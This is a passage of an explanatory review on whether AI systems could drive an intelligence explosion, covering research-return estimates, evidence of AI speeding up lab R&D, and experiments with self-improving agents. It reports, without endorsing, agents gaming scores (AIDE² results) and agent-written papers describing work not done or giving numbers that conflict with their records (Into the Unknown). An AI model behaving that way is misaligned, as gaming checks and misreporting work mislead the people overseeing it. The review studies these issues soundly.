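|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better chips | 1.17 | one half | 1.36 |
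| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 0.99 | one sixth | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to classify images at a fixed level | 0.92 | one sixth | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.09 | one sixth | 0.10 |

The last row comes from a study that retrained older models with and without particular inventions. The study explained a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If only progress that doesn't depend on scale would continue with a fixed number of chips, a software intelligence explosion would be far out of reach. That may be too pessimistic, since researchers who got more computing power every year had little reason to look for improvements that work without it.

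To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran a simulation that drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in 7%. The 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns.

Tadepalli explicitly rejects reading the 49% as the chance of an intelligence explosion. The share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and the weights in the average. With a central estimate just above 1 and a wide range on either side, roughly half the draws will land above the threshold, so a result near 50% mostly reflects how close the estimate is to the threshold. The simulation also relies on the model being right. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could prevent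 an explosion, and AI that judges research directions better than any person, which could cause one.

The simulation is more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress is the measurement most needed. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

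### How much research a more capable model adds

Cunningham and colleagues start from what a laboratory gains when it adopts a better model. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a product of three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The paper sets r, the return to research, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimates the third number at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With an r of 1, a laboratory has to double its research effort to double efficiency again, so the 4.5-point gain must be enough to double research effort. Each point must therefore increase research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

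Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity, which is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the increase would have been more than ninefold.

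Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, citing its small sample, its question framing, and the difficulty of judging such effects. If the true increase was only twofold, the return was about 4% per point.

But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the return has risen recently. Suppose the first eight points made engineers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight tripled their productivity. The total gain would still be about fourfold, but the recent return would be 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

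The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, while the estimates listed in the paper go up to tenfold. At tenfold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% calculated in the paper. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill, who wrote the paper with seven other economists, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

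In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the intelligence explosion?*, Naam estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Changing one growth rate is enough to close that smaller gap, so any precise figure for the shortfall, including Naam's, deserves caution.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Laboratories have better data than outside economists, and in 2026 they began to publish some of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Agents were working 3.1 standard eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since records began in January 2025.

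If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's research workforce would have quadrupled. OpenAI does not claim this and expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures. Its supply of chips had also grown, which would allow more experiments even without agents. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

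Activity is only a rough guide to progress, so METR tried to measure progress at Anthropic directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7.

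Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

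Outsiders cannot settle how much AI has accelerated R&D at Anthropic, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removal and says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it removed the evidence because the information could help its competitors.

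In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

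Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must plausibly be the cause. She thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded and calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early warning threshold at the time.

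Even if all this is right, a laboratory can double its pace once without speeding up any further, so Anthropic's threshold is not the same as an r of 1. Globaia, which summarised METR's findings, notes that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI cannot yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, which is a reason to take further acceleration seriously. But Anthropic has also been adding staff and chips, so the acceleration may not be self-sustaining.

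In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true. For instance, if other sources of progress are shrinking, AI could contribute a growing share of the gains while the total rises no faster than before.

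### A share of the work is not a rate of progress

Laboratories often report how much of their work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

These figures measure the share of work that is automated, which is different from how much faster the work gets done. Suppose the automated 26% now takes no time and people do everything else at the same pace as before. The staff then need 74% of the original time, so a 26-fold increase in the share has made them only about 1.35 times as fast. Each percentage point adds more speed than the one before. At 52%, the staff would be 2.1 times as fast as with no automation, and going from 90% to 95% would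 double their speed.

The calculation can also understate AI's effect, because AI may speed up the remaining 74% of the work without doing any of it alone. This is one way Anthropic's progress could have doubled while AI completed only about a quarter of the work alone.

AI also changes what work people choose to do. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. A reader of the blog objected more generally that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for this change. For example, if a team that writes ten careful test programs also asked an agent for a thousand, AI's share of the code would rise to 99%, even if the people did as much as before and the extra tests found nothing.

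Even a perfect measure of automation would not show how hard the next improvement is, so progress can still slow in a laboratory where AI does all the research.

### Diminishing returns or a test that is too easy?

Benchmarks measure what models can do, so they seem to avoid these problems. But most have a maximum score, and progress appears to slow as models approach it.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI research has diminishing returns, using a chart of scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. The yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi concludes that companies are making progress by using ever more resources, and that AI is not improving itself.

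Falling gains on such a test don't establish this, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model starts with a score of 50%, which means even odds of answering a question correctly. Its odds triple every year if progress is steady. If progress accelerates, they triple in the first year, quadruple in the second, and then rise fivefold and sixfold in the next two.

| Year | Steady case: score | Steady case: gain in points | Accelerating case: score | Accelerating case: gain in points |
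|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | – | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 75.0% | 25.0 | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 2 | 90.0% | 15.0 | 92.3% | 17.3 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 98.4% | 6.1 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 99.7% | 1.4 |

The gains shrink every year in both cases, and by the fourth year they are smaller for the faster-improving model. A chart of these scores would look much like El Louadi's. Researchers call such a test saturated, because nearly all the strong models get nearly all the questions right and the remaining differences in score are a poor measure of their abilities.

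Measures that leave more room for improvement show the opposite trend for much of the same period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, and that the change came in April 2024. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster that year. Unlike a percentage, the length of a task has no maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete tasks that took programmers about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that took them about three hours.

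The rise in spending is a better argument than the fall in gains, but it doesn't show that returns are too low for an explosion. El Louadi reasons that if AI were automating its own improvement, each further gain should take less effort. But progress can accelerate even while each doubling takes more effort, provided the AI workforce grows fast enough. Estimating r from El Louadi's spending figures would require comparing them with a measure of efficiency that can keep rising.

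Time horizons can eventually run into a similar problem, because measuring them requires long enough tasks. METR's suite has 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, but Tadepalli notes that only five of those times are based on actual human attempts, and the rest are estimates. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, so they are already working in the range where METR has the fewest measured human times.

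## Can a system understand and improve its own design?

The research tasks that AI systems complete today come with a goal and a way of measuring success, but designing a better successor may take more than that. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that an intelligence explosion cannot start until an AI system understands its own design. They expect the first real artificial general intelligence (AGI) to meet this condition almost by definition, because it would have every kind of intelligence that people have, and at least some people would understand its design. Average ability might not be enough, since people would still have to do the research if the AGI could only do housework. They therefore say the explosion begins when a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory".

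This reasoning assumes that people understand the systems they build. That was a natural assumption in 2011, but engineers now train neural networks whose inner workings they only partly understand. An AI system could match the best human engineers and still understand its own network no better than they do.

### Demands for self-knowledge

According to Chalmers, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, another of his commentators, held that nobody can design a system more intelligent than humans without complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology.

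Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that such knowledge would come slowly because of a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that developers can get the software only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045.

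Allen's complexity brake mainly slows the study of the brain. Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. AI developers have since made most of their progress without copying brains.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that even great intelligence would enable a mind to improve itself. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Chiang (2021) notes that many people have IQs of 130 or more, but none of them has found a way to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100. That ought to be easier than the human equivalent of an intelligence explosion, in which someone with an exceptionally high IQ works out how to raise it further and the improved person can then take the next, harder step.

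Engineers routinely copy a program, change one part of it and compare the two versions on a thousand tests. Nobody can do this with a brain, so brains are a poor guide to whether a system can understand and improve its own design.

Like Chollet, Chiang argues that self-improvement happens in civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. *Until Its Time Comes*, a critical response to his essay, mostly agrees. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, made a similar observation but drew the opposite conclusion. An individual scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but Hall sees no upper limit on what the scientific community can learn. He argues that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can also build one that emulates the scientific community.

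### Improvement by trial and measurement

Chalmers replied to Aleksander that complete self-knowledge is probably unnecessary. Engineers could emulate a brain by brute force and work out the theory later by experimenting on the emulation. Artificial evolution and machine learning could also produce intelligence by routes quite different from the human one, so people could use these methods without understanding their own minds.

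The way today's AI systems are developed supports this reply. A developer who wants a better model changes the training program, the training data or the software around the model, tries the change on a small scale, and keeps it if the scores go up. The developer doesn't need to know which of the model's billions of numbers changed, or why the new ones work better. An AI system can follow the same procedure.

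*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a version of the problem that could recur at every level of intelligence. A squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and a system that at first understands itself completely may stop doing so as it grows more complex. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He also says that a system would need all of its memory to hold a complete model of itself. That would rule out a complete self-simulation, but designers rarely need one. An AI system can study one component at a time, test changes on a smaller model, and train its successor on other machines.

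*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the demand for self-understanding into a formal conjecture: only a program that reads, simulates and modifies its own source code can keep modifying itself indefinitely. Even if that is true in the paper's model, a trained network can take part in improving its successors without being able to read itself.

Trial and measurement still take some understanding, because most possible changes make a system worse. An AI designer has to propose changes that succeed often enough to make up for the failures, and it needs a test to tell them apart. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) treats such a test as a condition of any credible self-improvement. A model that trains on its own output learns to reproduce that output, so it improves only if an independent standard selects the better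 parts. The self-design assumption therefore depends less on whether a system understands itself than on how well it can test its changes.

### Naam's calculation

In 2014 Naam argued that even a very capable designer might fail to build its equal. If designing a mind of intelligence I takes an effort of I², an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes this calculation in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

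The figure of about 0.7 comes from setting the team's intelligence at 1, the AI's at 2, and the AI's available effort equal to its intelligence. Solving I² = 2 gives the new AI an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is about 0.7 times the first AI's.

The calculation contradicts its starting point, in which a team of intelligence 1 has built an AI of intelligence 2. If a designer of intelligence 2 can only reach √2, that team can only reach 1. In a follow-up post, Naam used a scale on which a designer of intelligence 1 can build a system of intelligence 2. Each unit of intelligence then supplies 4 units of effort, so the first AI supplies 8 and its successor reaches √8, or about 2.83.

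In both versions, every designer also starts from scratch. A real AI system would start from its own design, as human engineers do. If the first AI keeps the 4 units of effort already in its design and adds 8 of its own, its successor reaches √12, or about 3.46.

| Generation | Original calculation | Follow-up scale, starting from scratch | Follow-up scale, building on the last design |
|---|---|---|---|
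| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third | 1.19 | 3.36 | 5.09 |
| Fourth | 1.09 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Fifth | 1.04 | 3.83 | 8.57 |

If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, the first column of results shrinks towards 1, the second approaches 4, and the third keeps rising.

Gwern objects that an AI could always copy itself, so it would never have to accept a successor 70% as good. He also rejects the assumption that every generation gets the same resources. If the next step needs twice as much computation, the AI can look for more computers. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips is fixed, but the AI can still spend longer on the step or make its software more efficient.

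Naam's conclusion holds up better than his example. In the last column, the gain per generation levels off at about 2 points, which is linear growth, not an explosion. If intelligence replaces A in Jones's equation and λ is 1, an effort of I² corresponds to a β of 2, so r is 0.5. Any difficulty that grows faster than intelligence puts r below 1. Naam makes much the same point in his follow-up: "Almost any non-linear difficulty in boosting intelligence means that no runaway occurs."

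The calculation's weak point is the square, which Naam took from computational chemistry, where the fastest methods need effort proportional to the square of the problem's size. He offered it as an analogy for designing minds, not a measurement of AI research. The calculation also leaves out systems that are both more intelligent and cheaper to run, which would give a laboratory more designers as well as better ones.

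### What the theorems rule out

Some critics look for limits in mathematical logic, which would apply to every designer, however intelligent. Yampolskiy collects many such limits, starting with Rice's theorem. It states that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. High intelligence is such a property, so a system searching through arbitrary programs would have no reliable way to recognise an intelligent one.

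Yampolskiy accepts that programs written for a specific purpose avoid this problem. Limited tests also avoid it, since a laboratory can run a program on 500 tasks, with an hour for each, and see whether it solves 400. But the laboratory cannot learn from this how the program will behave on everything else. Yampolskiy adds that almost every change is a trade-off. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, a system needs a way to decide which is more intelligent, and it may have to judge abilities beyond its own.

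Löb's theorem affects systems that require proof. It says that a system can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, since it would then be able to prove every P, including false ones.

Suppose an AI will switch on a successor only after proving that the successor's reasoning is sound. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the AI would have to prove that its own reasoning is sound, which by Löb's theorem it cannot do without contradiction. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes this difficulty for a machine whose goal is to rewrite its source code to become more intelligent. One way to avoid it is to let the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts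 of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead constructs logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the contradiction.

Developers never prove that a new model is better than the last one. They rely on tests, and an AI designer can too. But tests give weaker protection than a proof would. Yampolskiy worries that bugs too small to affect test scores could accumulate over many generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors.

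Another limit is that a program gains little information by improving itself without outside input. A program's algorithmic information is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney, whose proof Yampolskiy summarises, considers a program that writes an improved successor without outside input, which then writes another, and so on. Anyone who has the first program can reproduce the nth by running the series and stopping at n, so the nth contains hardly more information than the first program and the number n together. Writing down a number as large as a million takes only about 20 bits, so the millionth successor gains about 20 bits and a small fixed overhead.

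That would be a severe limit if capability depended only on algorithmic information, but this measure ignores how long a computation takes. AlphaGo Zero needed little more than the rules of Go, a learning method and days of computation to surpass human players. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* describes such conservation laws as an upper limit that does not determine which practical method works, because a system with finite resources can use some forms of the same information much more easily than others. AI research also has plenty of outside input, because every experiment adds information that was not in the program that designed it.

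Yampolskiy also gives a short argument that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program that cannot solve a problem modifies itself and then solves it, the modification was part of its solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. This argument works only if "can solve" means "would solve eventually, after any amount of learning". By that standard, a child who will one day study calculus can already do calculus. An intelligence explosion concerns what a system can do at a given time with given resources, which can improve greatly even if the set of problems it could eventually solve never changes.

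### The argument from hardness

A related objection is that machines can improve but would gain little from it. As Gwern reconstructs the argument, most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to classes of problems that become very hard very quickly as they get larger, so even the best agent could solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Slightly larger solutions would bring only slightly larger rewards, so superhuman AI would change little.

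Difficulty can grow extremely fast. If a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

Gwern replies that hardness results usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, while practical users can accept an approximate answer to a typical case. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and every known exact method takes impractically long in the worst case. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Computers also beat people at Go, which is hard in the same technical sense.

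Small advantages can also add up to large ones. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882. Komodo would score about 94% against him on average in a single game, but it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Human brains seem to have diminishing returns too. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats but are hardly 113 times better at most things cats do. Even so, the difference was enough for people to reshape the planet.

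In October 2026 the argument lost one of its theoretical supports, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis stated that every exact method for solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, in which a Claude model had found the main algorithm without human input.

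The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. For illustration, a method that takes 2^√n steps can handle 2,500 variables in about a quadrillion steps (2⁵⁰), while a 2ⁿ method can handle only 50. A computer a thousand times faster raises these to 3,600 and 60. More computing power can therefore give an agent a much larger advantage than the old hypothesis allowed.

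But the refutation does not make 3-SAT easy. The problem is still NP-hard, and whether P equals NP remains open. A better growth rate also doesn't guarantee a faster program for problems of practical size. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues relies on a different assumption, which the refutation leaves intact. Many other hardness results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and have now lost that support. Gwern had listed widely believed but unproven conjectures among the weak points of the hardness argument, and an AI system has now disproved one such conjecture.

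None of this shows how hard it is to design a better AI system. Researchers have begun to test that more directly.

### Experiments on AI that improves AI

According to Hall, researchers worked for decades on programs that could improve themselves, but every such program stopped improving at a disappointingly low level, which led many researchers to speak of a "bootstrap fallacy". The best known of these programs were AM and Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Hall suspected that the programs were below some threshold of ability. He compared them to chimpanzees, which can learn but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it.

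Language models gave such programs a much better source of ideas. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Gemini models propose changes to a program, automated evaluators score the results, and an evolutionary search develops them further. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the system made one operation used in training Gemini itself 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* adds that a better scheduling method freed 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

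These savings are valuable to a company of Google's size, but they form a very weak feedback loop. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1%. The gap between 23% and 1% suggests that the operation took only about a twentieth of the training time, so speeding it up further would achieve little.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) describes a system that improves the program making the improvements. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The new system tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It started with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with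 high scores and few descendants. That agent studied the records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system archived every new version that could still edit code, even if it scored worse, because it might lead to a better version later.

The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The improvements included better editing tools and handling of long texts. The self-rewriting version also did better than a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making further improvements.

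The agents couldn't change the language model or the procedure that chose which of them to develop. Because the agents' task was programming, Zhang and colleagues could assume that agents that scored better on programming tests were also better at rewriting code. Other abilities may not carry over so directly. *What Improves, Who Drives It* warns that a system can keep producing better agents without getting better at producing improvements.

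### AIDE² and the ignition test

The company Weco AI built a system called AIDE² to test this on AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day run without human help. One agent rewrote the code of a second, which then worked on a set of AI research and development tasks with a fixed budget. The system kept a rewrite only if the second agent's solutions scored better on data that agent had never seen. Because the budget was fixed, an agent could not raise its score by spending more.

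The system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on four benchmarks not used in the selection.

The improved agents also cheated less. On a separate set of programming tasks, the initial agent raised its measured score without a matching real improvement in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-engineered agent. There were only 38 cases, so the final and human-engineered agents differed by about three cases.

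In the main run, the human-engineered agent did all the rewriting, so the rewritten agent got better at research tasks but never had to improve itself. Srikanth and colleagues added an "ignition test", in which an AI-designed agent from partway through the run took over the rewriting. They ran this agent and the human-engineered one three times each, and the final scores averaged 0.780 and 0.782 respectively. The AI-designed agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but with so few runs, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

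An intelligence explosion requires each improver to be better than the last. The ignition test comes closer to measuring this than a benchmark score does. An AI-designed improver that roughly equals a human-engineered one is impressive but doesn't yet show acceleration.

AIDE² also supports Chalmers's reply to Aleksander, because the system improved a design that nobody fully understood. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts of the final agent make it better and which are useless leftovers from earlier rewrites. One rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, didn't change the agent's choice in any of the test runs they checked.

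Both AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the software around a frozen model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that an agent's returns must diminish as long as the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. Rewriting its own tools and tests may enlarge that set for a while, but the frozen model still eventually limits how much the agent can improve. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but does not run it. Removing the limit would mean training new models, which Zhang and colleagues left for later because of the cost.

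### Research without a fixed score

All these systems had an automatic score to improve, but researchers also have to decide what is worth measuring and notice when a whole approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so it could not look up the findings. They then asked researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

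The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate credits for experiments. It did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on technical errors.

Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first attempts, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. In one project it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other it gave up all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such solution existed. It used less than half of its model budget on each project.

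The agent's automated reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same reasons as the human experts. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but it never started over, so better criticism alone would not have saved the papers. It is also unclear how good the criticism was, since a reviewer that rejects every paper regardless of quality would have given the same verdicts.

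Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same failures appeared. Both models are now out of date, and they could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

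A larger test from October 2026 includes newer models. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to suggest follow-ups to their own papers and state what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. The 15 projects were mostly in physics, chemistry and materials science, with some in machine learning. Nine AI agents attempted all of them, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. Of these papers, 114 failed a check for honesty, usually because the paper described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that conflicted with the agent's own records.

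GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. A paper failed if it missed a single condition. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own work, which makes the apparent rapid progress by OpenAI's models less certain.

Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores. If most progress comes from raising scores, agents with these weaknesses could still do most of the work of building their successors. If progress requires occasionally abandoning one direction for a better one, its speed will depend on people as long as agents respond to a rejected idea by adding caveats to it.

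## Limits set by compute, experiments and time

An AI researcher that had plenty of good ideas and understood its own design perfectly would still have to test those ideas. Testing often requires training a model, which takes chips, data and time. If extra thinking cannot make up for a shortage of these, an intelligence explosion could stall even if research labour has good returns.

### When one part of the work stays slow

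Suppose a research project takes ten months, nine for coding and analysis and one for an experiment. If AI makes the coding and analysis s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 10 ÷ (1 + 9/s)

If s is 10, the project takes 1.9 months and is 5.3 times as fast. If s is 100, it is 9.2 times as fast. Even if the coding and analysis take no time, the experiment still takes a month, so the project can be at most ten times as fast, as in Thorstad's example of an algorithm.

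To gain even that much, the laboratory has to run ten times as many experiments a year. If the slow part were human work, researchers freed from other tasks could do it. Eth and Davidson point out in their Forethought report that once AI can do 95% of the tasks, human researchers can all move to the last 5%, which then gets 20 times as much effort. But chips that already run day and night have no spare capacity. Faster thinking then helps only if the researchers learn more from each experiment or design experiments that need less compute.

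Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to describe how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. The σ of 0.61 in Tadepalli's model is an elasticity of this kind between research tasks, while Burtsev's σ is unrelated. A standard formula for research effort is

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight given to computing power. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

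If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and labour alone can raise research effort without limit. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. The ten-month project corresponds to a σ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.1. The table keeps that γ and holds computing power fixed.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times |
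|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | 3,981 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 83 | 8,118 |

The last three rows are still fairly close with ten times the labour, but they differ by a factor of hundreds with 10,000 times the labour. The gradual growth of human research staffs is therefore a poor guide to what a sudden, very large increase in AI researchers would achieve.

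### Can labour replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at leading AI companies. They first worked out how σ changes the conditions for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, as in the basic growth equation. If σ is 1, λ counts only in proportion to the weight of labour, as in Davidson and Houlden's formula. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so proportional improvements get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

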